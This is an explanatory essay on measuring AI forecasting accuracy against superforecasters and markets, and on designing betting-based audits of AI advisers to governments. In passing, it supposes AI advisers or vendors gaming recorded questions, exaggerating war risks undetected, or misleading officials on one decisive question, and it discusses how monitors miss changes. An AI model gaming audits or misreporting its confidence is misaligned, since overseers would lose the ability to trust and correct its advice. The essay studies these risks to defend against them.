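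In autumn 2025, the best model on the leaderboard was GPT-4.5, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.101 against 0.081 for the superforecasters. Bastani and colleagues projected that AI would catch up in November 2026, but it happened a few months sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The p-values were 0.41 for a system from the company Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

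These high p-values don't prove that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate, because a small or noisy sample can also produce them. The Institute adds that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time, and that the results may change as more questions resolve. It also says the results are more consistent with the systems matching the superforecasters than with beating them. This evidence ranks the forecasters but doesn't show whether any system's probabilities are calibrated.

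The leaderboard's 0–100 scale also needs care. The Institute adds the markets' average Brier score, C, to each adjusted score and converts the sum to

100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C)).

Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' score on this scale fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although neither their forecasts nor their adjusted score on market questions changed. C rose by more than a third because market prices were less accurate on the newer questions. The Forecasting Research Institute concedes that the scale is not a proper scoring rule, but says this doesn't affect the ranking.

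### The objection from Good Judgment

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied within days in *Not So Fast*, objecting that the Institute compared steadily improving AI systems with human forecasts from July 2024. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. The company also points out that some "market" questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, resemble dataset questions more than the problems governments face.

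ForecastBench shows only that AI systems have matched what individual superforecasters produced in one session. A team with time to revise might still forecast better than the AI systems. The Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which would remove the two-year gap, but no results had appeared by early December.

Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. According to the system's explanation of one forecast, it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market put it in the low 90s. The superforecasters were right, but this one success is weak evidence, because a bet on a cut at a market probability of, for example, 92% could have earned at most about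 9%.

### Accuracy compared with the market price

Dominus compared the accuracy of the market price with that of every ForecastBench entry that had at least 50 resolved market questions. Of these 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price and none was significantly more accurate. These results include a correction for running so many tests, which aims to keep false findings to about 5% of those reported.

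Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that these two deserve an uncorrected test because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which the Institute singled out for leading the same leaderboard. Of the 527 entries, 90 were not clearly worse than the market. If none of those 90 had a real advantage, we would still expect about two to look significantly better than the market by luck.

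The test uses ForecastBench's adjusted scores, which subtract the score of a price about ten days newer than the one forecasters were shown, although Dominus describes the baseline as the price they were shown. On 3,175 questions, the newer price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 compared with 0.0843 for the older one. Some of the 442 entries may therefore have lost to the newer price but not to the older one. In a simpler comparison, 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard scored no better than the older price, and 239 scored no better than the newer one.

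Much of the AI systems' accuracy on these questions comes from being shown the market price. The Institute runs its own set of basic models with and without the price. Without it, they scored 51.5 on the 0–100 scale, where answering 50% every time scores 50. With it, they scored 68.1, which is lower than the roughly 70.9 they would have scored by copying the price exactly.

### Matching people and adding to the price

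A system can be as accurate as superforecasters without adding any information to the market price. If the superforecasters on some set of questions are exactly as accurate as the market, a system that copies every price will match them, but a ministry could get the same numbers free from the market's website. GPT-4.5 came close to copying the market. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and on 26 of 122 questions it gave exactly the market's figure.

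The two hypotheses also explain some results that seem to conflict. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that the average forecast of a group of language models had about twice the market's Brier score, whereas an earlier study by Schoenegger and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between a similar group and a human crowd. The people in the earlier study answered separately and at the same time. Market traders choose questions they know about, react to each other and keep updating, so their price is harder to match.

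A forecaster can also be less accurate than the market price and still help improve it. Suppose a market gives 50% to each of 100 events. An AI adviser gives 90% to 50 of them, of which 33 happen, and 10% to the other 50, of which 17 happen. The adviser is badly overconfident, but its forecasts separate the more likely events from the less likely ones, which the market's prices don't.

| Forecast | Brier score |
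|---|---|
| Market: 50% for all 100 | 0.250 |
| Adviser: 90% or 10% | 0.282 |
| Average of the two: 70% or 30% | 0.226 |

A Skeptic who bet against the market using the adviser's own probabilities of 90% and 10% would lose money, but one who replaced them with 70% and 30% would multiply the starting capital by 20 after about 62 such questions. A test of whether the adviser beats the price, like Dominus's, would not detect the useful information in the adviser's forecasts.

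*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that its specialized AI system was less accurate than the market price on heavily traded markets. But a weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the AI forecasts, was more accurate than either one, even on questions that weren't used to set the weights. This is direct evidence that the AI forecasts added information the price didn't already include.

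Language models without special tools seem to add much less information beyond the market price. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) covers about 371,000 model forecasts from 25 ForecastBench rounds. For each model, the researchers measured how much adding its forecasts to the market price improved predictions of the outcomes. The average gain in log-likelihood was about 0.001 per question, compared with about 0.09 for superforecasters. The models' average gain did not grow between 2024 and 2026.

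These gains are in the same units as the growth of Skeptic's log capital. At those rates, a bettor who combined the forecasts with the price optimally would need about 33 questions to turn 1 unit into 20 using the superforecasters' forecasts, and about 3,000 using a typical model's. The superforecasters' figure is uncertain because it comes from 23 people in a single round. Vaticinus, which also develops its own forecasting systems, found that systems with research tools did somewhat better than models alone. This is consistent with the result in *AIA Forecaster*. Vaticinus's measure corrects for miscalibration before scoring a forecast, so it gives evidence that forecasts add information but not that they are calibrated.

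AI forecasts may help most when traders are unsure of the outcome. *TimeSeek* (2026) found that models did best relative to the market when the price was near 50% and worst when traders largely agreed. Dominus found the same pattern on ForecastBench, where about half the market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%, which leaves a system little room to improve.

### Professionals against bots

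Metaculus compares humans and AI systems on the same questions at the same time, which avoids the two-year gap in ForecastBench. In its FutureEval tournaments, AI systems ("bots") compete against ten professional forecasters whose answers the bots cannot see. The spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before March 15. The professionals answered 99 of the questions.

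Metaculus chose the ten bots with the best results on the other questions and combined their forecasts into a team, mostly by taking the median. Choosing the bots on separate questions matters, because a team of the luckiest bots on the 99 shared questions would have looked better than it was. On a yes-or-no question, the team's score against the professionals is

100 × ln(bots' probability of what happened / professionals' probability of it).

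*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score for each season so far. A score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did.

| Season | Bots' average score | Significant win for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
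| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In spring 2026, the 95% range for the bots' average was −4.87 to 2.37, and a one-sided test of whether the professionals were better gave a p-value of 0.247. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. The bots did worse than the professionals on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and better on numerical ones (+3.47), though both groups of questions were small.

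The summer result was a statistical tie, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. The p-value and the gap imply a 95% range of roughly six points either side of zero, so an advantage as large as the professionals had in 2025 is very unlikely.

In spring, nine of the ten individual professionals beat every bot, and in summer four did. Adding more bots to the team made its forecasts worse. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, so a ministry can't assume that averaging forecasts from more AI advisers will improve the result.

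FutureEval ranks forecasters on short-term questions. It doesn't test whether the bot team's or the professional team's probabilities are calibrated, and the tie between the teams doesn't show whether the bots' forecasts contain any information that the professionals' forecasts lack.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is an open contest with about fifty questions each season, such as who will win an election in Nepal. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that humans took the top two places in spring 2026 and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. In July, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), whose author works with Preseen, reports that by August 20 a bot was leading and bots held five of the top ten places. AI systems finished first and second in September,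 AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

The 15% forecast was itself a one-off probability, and the most that a bet against it could have returned was 6.7 times the stake.

The Cup is weaker evidence than FutureEval because luck strongly affects who finishes first among many contestants over fifty questions. Only two of the humans in the spring top ten were also in the top ten midway through the summer contest.

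Some AI developers cite trading profits instead. One told Astral Codex Ten that an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. If true, that is strong evidence that the system found mispriced bets. But *Foresight Arena* (2026) notes that profit also depends on timing, bet size and appetite for risk. A system with accurate probabilities can lose money through bad timing. Losses also get less publicity than wins, so reported profits may be unrepresentative.

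### Leaked answers in backtests

Questions take months or years to resolve, so researchers often use backtests, in which they ask an AI system to forecast past events as if from an earlier date. This is risky because the system may have access to the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways this can happen.

- **The question gives the answer away.** Suppose a researcher in 2025 uses the question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?", which someone could have asked in 2021. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a system that knows the researcher already has the answer can deduce that it is no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another had this kind of flaw.
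- **Search results contain later information.** Web pages change without a new publication date, and search engines rank old pages using what people now find important. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic.
- **Training data runs past the stated cutoff.** A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 gave the date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November, after a prompt claimed a later cutoff. It may have guessed the date from earlier news.

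Even a partial leak can greatly improve a score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leak as pulling the honest forecast h part of the way, w, toward the outcome y. The Brier score then becomes

(1 − w)²(h − y)².

Suppose a forecaster without leaked information gives a ceasefire a 60% chance of lasting, and it lasts. The forecast's Brier score is 0.16, where 0 is perfect. If a leak moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 80%, the score falls to 0.04, so moving halfway produces three-quarters of the possible improvement. Leaks help most on surprising outcomes, where a forecaster without them would have scored badly.

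The usual check for leaked answers compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this doesn't work. They tested five leading models only on ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, so the models couldn't have memorized the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, by up to 0.061 on the Brier scale, probably because models have fresher knowledge about events soon after their cutoff. The check would mistake this difference for a leak. Similar scores before and after the cutoff don't prove that there was no leak either, and collecting more forecasts of the same kind can't settle whether there was one.

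To measure how much memorized answers improved a model's record, researchers need an outside reference, such as the model's exact training cutoff or a second model. If they know the cutoff, they can look for a sudden jump in errors there, because background knowledge should go out of date gradually, while memorized answers stop abruptly. The second model should be one whose training ended before any of the test events, so it can't have memorized their outcomes. Suppose the first model's average Brier score worsens by 0.05 after its cutoff and the second model's worsens by 0.02 over the same dates. If both models' background knowledge goes out of date at the same rate, memorized answers improved the first model's earlier scores by 0.03.

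ForecastBench and FutureEval avoid leaked answers more simply, by registering each forecast before anyone knows the outcome. The *Financial Times* test was a backtest, so its result depends on how well its controls kept leaked answers out.

### What live questions don't fix

AI systems making live forecasts can still copy human ones. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving every system the current market price and measuring only how much it improves on that price.

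A forecaster can also gain by gambling when many questions have a common cause. Suppose the answers to 40 questions all depend on an election with even odds. A forecaster who says 50% to each gets a Brier score of 0.25, while one who picks a winner and answers every question with certainty gets either a perfect 0 or the worst possible score of 1. The gambler's expected score is twice as bad, but the gambler still wins half the time. When many systems compete, the top one may have got there through a bet like this, so Paleka and colleagues recommend testing systems over several separate periods.

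A forecaster's record also depends on the choice of questions and scoring rule. In one count, about half of ForecastBench's 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflict and followed a few templates. The average Brier score gives little credit for skill with rare events. Suppose 50 questions have a base rate of 50% and another 50 have a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who answers the 5% questions perfectly but gives the base rate on the others scores 0.125. A forecaster who gives the base rate on the 5% questions but averages 0.15 on the others, instead of 0.25, gets a better overall score of about 0.10. A ministry that worries mainly about rare disasters might prefer the first forecaster.

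These contests barely cover many kinds of policy questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on standard questions, and that researchers need to learn how far this success carries over to other kinds of questions. One example is a conditional forecast, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

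### Betting tests of AI forecasts

No published study appears to have applied test martingales or e-values to AI forecasts of world events. The closest work is on other kinds of forecast. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* tests forecasts from statistical models, and Antonov and colleagues test an AI model's forecasts of store sales.

FutureEval's scores can be roughly converted into Skeptic's capital, because both are based on the same logarithms. The bots' average score on the 63 yes-or-no questions in spring 2026 was −2.51. A Skeptic who bet against the bot team using the professionals' probabilities, and reinvested everything after each question, would have turned 1 unit into about 4.9. But many of these questions were open at the same time, so 4.9 is not a valid e-value. Averaging the overlapping bets would probably give much less evidence against the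 bots.

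## Using these tests to audit AI advice to governments

FutureEval's questions overlapped in time, which makes them awkward for a betting test. A ministry can avoid this problem by deciding what to record, when to ask and how to bet before it asks its first question.

### What to record

Suppose a foreign ministry takes forecasts from an AI adviser all year. An audit office, independent of the vendor and the officials who use the advice, records every forecast.

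| Entry | Example | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Exact question | Will the ceasefire signed on 3 March still hold on 7 April? | Disagreement over what the adviser claimed |
| Rule for settling it | It has failed if the UN mission reports 25 or more combat deaths in any week | Arguments afterwards about what "hold" means |
| Time | 4 March, 09:12 | Forecasts made after the news |
| Model version | Version, prompt, tools and settings | Mixing the records of different systems |
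| Information supplied | Copies of all documents and search results | Blaming the adviser for facts it never had |
| Answer | 80%, or a refusal | Deleting bad forecasts later |

An AI model may give a different number each time someone asks, so the office also has to decide in advance which answer counts, such as the median of five runs. Otherwise officials could keep asking until they got the number they wanted. If the adviser refuses to answer, the office records a fallback forecast named in the contract.

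### Who bets, and when

The audit office plays Skeptic. Before the first question, it writes a rule that turns each of the adviser's forecasts into a bet, and leaves a sealed copy with a third party so that neither side can manipulate the test. The office logs each bet after the forecast arrives and before anyone knows the outcome. The office should bet using only information that the adviser also had.

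A simple way to handle questions that are open at the same time is to ask them in batches, such as four questions every five weeks, with each batch settling before the next begins. The office averages the four betting factors within a batch and multiplies the averages across batches.

The office also decides in advance what happens at each level of capital. At 5, it could review the failed claims. At 20, officials could have to get a second forecast before acting on the adviser's, and at 100 the ministry could suspend the adviser. If the adviser's probabilities are right, Ville's inequality limits the chance that the capital ever reaches 5 to at most 20%, with limits of 5% for reaching 20 and 1% for reaching 100. The ministry can accept more false alarms for a review than for a suspension because an unnecessary review does little harm.

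### A year of 40 claims

Suppose every batch contains two claims about conflicts and two about the economy. On each topic, the adviser gives one claim 90% and the other 80%.

The office suspects overconfidence, so its rule replaces the adviser's odds with their square root. A forecast of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 75%. A forecast of 80% becomes 67%. If a claim at either level comes true, the office's stake is multiplied by 0.83. If the claim fails, the stake is multiplied by 2.5 for a 90% forecast and by 1.67 for an 80% forecast. The office puts half its capital in an account that bets on all four claims and half in one that bets only on the conflict claims.

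| Batch | Claims that failed | All-claims account | Conflict account | Total capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | None | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| 2 | Conflict 80% | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| 3 | Economy 80% | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| 4 | Conflict 90% | 0.57 | 0.72 | 1.29 |
| 5 | Conflict 90% and 80% | 0.82 | 1.51 | 2.33 |
| 6 | Conflict 80% | 0.86 | 1.88 | 2.74 |
| 7 | Economy 90% | 1.07 | 1.57 | 2.64 |
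| 8 | Conflict 90% and 80% | 1.56 | 3.27 | 4.84 |
| 9 | Conflict 80%, economy 80% | 1.96 | 4.09 | 6.04 |
| 10 | Conflict 90% | 2.45 | 6.81 | 9.26 |

In batch 4, for example, the all-claims account grows by a factor of (2.5 + 3 × 0.83)/4 = 1.25, and the conflict account by (2.5 + 0.83)/2 = 1.67.

The total passes 5 after the ninth batch, so the review starts about 45 weeks into the year. Three of the 20 economic claims failed, as many as the forecasts implied, but nine of the 20 conflict claims failed, when the forecasts implied three. The reviewers would read the nine failed conflict claims and look for a cause, such as stale sources or a badly worded settling rule. The adviser isn't excused if most of those claims concern one war, because it had the results of the earlier claims when it made the later forecasts.

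Unlike the averaging, the z test assumes that claims in the same batch are unrelated, so its result of −2.7 for the whole year may not be stronger evidence than a capital of 9.26, even though it looks stronger. The ministry also can't tell how large a correction to make. Six of the ten conflict claims at 90% came true, which would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88% even if the claims were unrelated.

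### How regulators test banks' risk models

Banks have worked under a similar system for decades. Each day, a bank that uses its own risk model must state its 99% value-at-risk, the loss it expects to exceed on only one day in a hundred. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international standards for bank regulation, compares each day's figure with that day's result over 250 trading days. A day with a larger loss is called an exception, and an accurate model should produce about 2.5 exceptions over that period.

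| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier for required capital |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 |
| Amber | 5–9 | 1.70 to 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 |

A bad record can raise the multiplier by a third, which gives the bank a reason not to understate its risk. In the red zone, the supervisor may also forbid the bank to use the model. The bank has to document and explain every exception, and a day with missing figures counts as one. The rule on missing figures would suit AI advice too, because no one would gain by losing the record of a bad forecast.

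The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains why there are three zones. If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would wrongly reject 10.8% of accurate models and still accept 43.9% of models whose losses exceed the limit twice as often as they should. If they waited for ten exceptions, they would almost never reject an accurate model but would accept 97% of the faulty ones. No single threshold keeps both errors low, so supervisors ask for more information when a model falls in the amber zone.

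A ministry could use the same method to set boundaries for 40 unrelated claims, each given a 90% probability, of which four should fail. The amber zone would run from seven to 11 failures, and the red zone from 12 up. An adviser whose 90% claims came true only 80% of the time would still finish in the green zone in about 29% of years.

Banks can also separate errors in the forecast from the effects of what traders did next. They calculate each day's result twice, once with actual trading and once as if they had kept the previous day's positions, and the larger count of exceptions applies. A ministry cannot do this, because if diplomats act on a warning and the ceasefire holds, nobody can calculate what would have happened without their action.

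### E-backtesting

The traffic-light test needs a fixed period, and it ignores the size of the losses beyond the limit. Basel's capital rules have since moved to expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, which is harder to test. Wang, Wang and Ziegel (2025), in *E-backtesting*, propose a betting test for it. The bank reports its value-at-risk z and its expected shortfall r. With both set for the worst 2.5% of days, a loss of x gives

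e = max(x − z, 0) / (0.025 × (r − z)).

If both forecasts are right, the expected value of e is 1. The regulator stakes a share λ of its capital each day, which multiplies the capital by 1 − λ + λe. It can use past data to choose λ, but must choose it before the loss arrives.

Suppose a bank reports a value-at-risk of $10 million and an expected shortfall of $14 million, and the regulator stakes 2% of its capital. On a day with a loss below $10 million, e is zero and the regulator's capital falls by 2%. A loss of $16 million gives an e of 60 and multiplies the capital by 2.18. If the bank had reported an expected shortfall of $18 million, the same loss would have multiplied the capital by 1.58.

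Overstating its risk helps a bank pass the test. Wang and colleagues accept this because regulators worry mainly about banks that hold too little capital, and a bank that overstates its risk has to hold more, which is costly. An AI adviser that exaggerates the risk of war faces no such penalty, and its warnings could start a mobilization. A ministry therefore needs to bet against forecasts that are too high as well as those that are too low.

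Ruodu Wang describes a trial on daily returns of the NASDAQ Composite index from 2005 to 2021. The test rejected simple forecasting methods within months of the 2007–2008 financial crisis. Methods that allowed for more extreme losses took longer to be rejected, but a forecast deliberately set 10% higher than the best of them was never rejected. Wang suggests several alarm levels, from monitoring to rejection, and the trial marked when capital reached 2, 5 and 10. A later paper, *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026), removes the need for a reported value-at-risk, but evidence then builds more slowly.

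### Intelligence forecasts

The closest precedent for a ministry's questions is a Canadian study, *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014). It scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave probabilities on a scale from 0 to 10 in internal drafts and removed them from the finished reports.

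The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their average Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for always forecasting the overall share of events that happened. The analysts were underconfident, in that events they called likely happened more often than they predicted. Their underconfidence was greater on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers.

The analysts chose what to forecast, and some forecasts may have been easy, such as a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Mandel and Barnes had experts grade the forecasts' difficulty, and accuracy stayed high on the harder ones, but no rival forecaster answered the same questions.

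Much of the work was deciding whether each forecast had come true. Of 1,943 forecasts with numbers, about 20% had an ambiguous result, usually because the wording was too vague. Two outside experts judged the same 50 forecasts and agreed on 90% of them. When Mandel and Barnes gave the ambiguous cases partial scores, the Brier score rose to 0.090.

They also found they could correct the underconfidence by moving each forecast to a more extreme point on the analysts' scale. This cut the typical gap between forecasts and frequencies from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points, but it also turned every 90% forecast into 100%. In a betting test, a single failure at 100% would bring an unlimited loss, so a ministry that corrected an AI adviser this way should keep the adjusted forecasts below 100%.

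Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about a decade of this Canadian research and again reported high accuracy and underconfidence. They found that accuracy falls considerably when readers interpret words such as "likely" for themselves. They also note that most intelligence organizations don't track the accuracy of their forecasts.

Officials who answer quickly are instead overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) draws on 63,130 judgments from 1,894 national security officials in more than 40 countries. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 58% of the time. These were survey answers, mostly about current facts, so they measure intuition rather than finished analysis. Two minutes of training significantly reduced the overconfidence.

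An audit office can't assume it knows whether an adviser is overconfident or underconfident. The rule in the 40-claim example bets only on overconfidence and would probably have lost money against the Canadian analysts. The office should bet part of its starting capital on underconfidence.

### Continuous audits of AI systems

Researchers have also begun to build betting tests for AI systems that answer questions with known or checkable answers. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) let an auditor choose each test case after seeing the previous results. The hypothesis being tested is that the model reaches a target score on every group of cases above a certain size. The auditor bets against this hypothesis on the group where the model looks weakest.

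Suppose the target is 90% correct and the auditor bets as if the rate were 70%. Each wrong answer multiplies the auditor's capital by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each right one by 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78. If the model gets only 60% right on questions about treaty texts, the capital reaches 20 times its starting value after about ten answers. In the paper's experiments, the method sometimes reached a conclusion with as few as 20 observations.

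A second bet tests the auditor's hypothesis that its search will find a weak group within a set budget. If that hypothesis is rejected, the model has passed this audit. Passing shows that the model is sound everywhere only if the auditor's method is certain to find a weak group eventually when one exists, and the budget is large enough. The method also assumes that the auditor can keep drawing fresh cases from any group it chooses, which a ministry can do with document summaries but not with ceasefires.

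*CELEUS* (2026) estimates a model's average performance on a fixed pool of questions, with a margin of error that remains valid after every answer. It checks the most informative questions first and uses predicted scores for the rest. This reduced the number of answers to check by 54% to 62% compared with other methods. The model must stay the same throughout. To apply the result beyond the pool, an auditor must also assume that the questions are independent draws from one population, and widen the margin. If the auditor allows a 5% chance of error for this step, the margin grows by about 21 percentage points on either side for a pool of 40 questions, and by about four for a pool of 1,000.

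### When the alarms never stop

A guarantee against false alarms protects an agency only if its assumptions hold in practice. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) tested a monitor on the errors of a small program that corrected forecasts from three AI time-series models as new data arrived. The forecasts covered electricity use, transformer temperatures, weather and road traffic.

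The monitor used a conformal test martingale, which bets that the errors are not exchangeable, meaning that their order carries information. It doesn't bet against stated probabilities. At each step, the monitor bet that the newest error would be unusually large when ranked against the previous 250. When the capital reached 20, the monitor raised an alarm, made the program adapt faster and started betting again from 1.

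By Ville's inequality, exchangeable errors would have raised alarms in at most about seven of the 135 runs on average. All 135 runs raised alarms, some more than 1,000 times. The same monitor raised an alarm in at most one of 60 runs on artificial exchangeable data, so the alarms were not simply due to faulty code. When Han and Qu fed the whole system artificial data with no drift, all 60 runs raised alarms. The system's errors were therefore not exchangeable even without drift, but this check doesn't show which part of the system was responsible.

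The automatic response then made the forecasts worse. During a disturbance in the weather data, repeated alarms kept the program in its fast-adapting state, and its error at the worst moment was about 12 times what it would have been without the monitor. With the other two forecasting models, the errors grew uncontrollably in all six runs. The useful part of the system was a simple rule that limited the influence of isolated extreme errors, though it came with no guarantee.

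These alarms don't contradict Ville's inequality, since its premise was false. A test that bets against an adviser's stated probabilities doesn't need exchangeable errors, so it wouldn't fail for this reason. But it has other premises, such as that the questions are settled honestly and that the bets don't use secret information. An audit office should therefore run its full procedure on simulated forecasts with correct probabilities, and count the alarms, before using it on a real adviser. An alarm should lead to human review or another step that does little harm if the alarm is false, not to automatically retraining the adviser or switching it off during a crisis.

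Such a monitor can also fail to raise an alarm when it should. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) and *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026) show that, when the data are independent, these tests miss any change that leaves the distribution of the monitored scores the same. Suppose an adviser says 70% about events that happen half the time, then switches to saying 30% about similar events. A monitor that tracks only the size of each error would miss the switch, because errors of 0.3 and 0.7 are equally common before and after it. Betting directly against the forecasts can detect both the overestimates and the later underestimates.

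### Updates, many advisers and easy questions

A vendor may replace the model several times a year. The office's capital remains a valid test of all the forecasts the ministry received, but it may reveal little about the version now in use. Restarting with fresh money at each update would erase a bad adviser's record every few months. The office can instead set aside part of its starting capital for each expected version and report the total. With four versions a year, though, each makes only ten claims. Even against an adviser whose 90% claims come true 70% of the time, the best bettor could expect a capital of only about 5 from ten claims settled one after another.

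The contract can require notice of updates and a period in which the old and new versions answer the same questions. Testing the new version on last year's questions is a poor substitute because it may have learned the answers in training.

A government with many advisers will get more false alarms. Among 100 advisers with perfect probabilities, up to 20 on average could reach a capital of 5, and up to five could reach 20. Ruodu Wang and Aaditya Ramdas published a stricter rule in 2022. The government ranks all 100 advisers by the capital won against them, and flags the top k if the capital against each is at least 1,000/k. This keeps the expected share of good advisers among those flagged to at most 10%. Flagging five advisers would require a capital of at least 200 against each, and flagging only one would require 1,000. The rule works even if several advisers use the same underlying model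 and make the same mistakes.

High-stakes claims are usually too rare to test separately. If an adviser gives three possible wars a 10% chance each and none breaks out, even a Skeptic that stakes all its capital against each war in turn ends with only 1.37 times what it started with. An adviser could therefore exaggerate the risk of war for decades without being detected.

Easy questions can hide errors on the few hard ones, because they improve an average score and can reduce Skeptic's capital. Under the square-root rule, a 99% forecast that comes true multiplies capital by about 0.92, so 30 of them would leave Skeptic with 8% of its money. If the adviser then failed on a 90% claim about a war, the capital would recover to only 19% of its starting level. In a separate account for questions about war, the same failure would raise the capital to 2.5 times its starting level. The ministry should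 therefore choose the questions itself and open that account before the year begins. But one failed 90% claim cannot multiply capital by more than ten, so the record is a weak deterrent to a vendor willing to mislead officials once, on the question that matters most.

### What current rules require

The EU's AI Act (2024) requires "high-risk" AI systems to be suitably accurate, and providers must state how accurate the systems are and how they measured this. Article 72 also requires providers to collect and analyze data on a system's performance throughout its life. The European Commission must publish guidance with a template for plans for this monitoring by 2 September 2027.

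These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, the rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Cooley gives 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. In the original Act, that date covered such systems already on the market when the rules began.

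An adviser that forecasts ceasefires or elections would probably not count as high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include geopolitical forecasting. The Act also exempts systems used only for defense or national security. Where it applies, it requires automatic logs, but they must be kept for only six months at minimum, and many forecasts take longer to resolve.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. In it, NIST advises organizations to check that a system is valid and reliable and to monitor it after deployment. Neither the AI Act nor the NIST framework includes a specific provision for recording each probability forecast with its outcome.

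### Should governments require a record?

The best argument for a compulsory record is that once officials know how a crisis ended, they can't reliably recover the exact question, the model version or the discarded forecasts. Keeping forty entries a year takes little work and lets outsiders test the advice with methods the ministry hadn't thought of. Mandel and Irwin recommend tracking accuracy for human analysts as well, to support accountability and learning.

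Critics can reply that a compulsory record would change the advice. Officials might ask more questions with clear-cut answers and fewer about whether a policy is wise. Vendors might tune their systems to the recorded questions, and analysts might avoid putting a number on anything sensitive. A good record could also reassure people falsely. Zhou and colleagues similarly warn against making broad claims of safety from AI audits when the auditor is weak.

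A government can still keep a record of an AI adviser's forecasts despite these objections, but they are reasons not to treat a good record as a license. It could require the record by law, publish it after a delay where secrecy allows, and review the adviser after a bad result. It should not set a pass mark that exempts an adviser from further checks, because an adviser with no relevant knowledge may be able to reach it. Even if an adviser's last 40 claims were good, officials deciding about war would still need its reasons and a second forecast from a different source.
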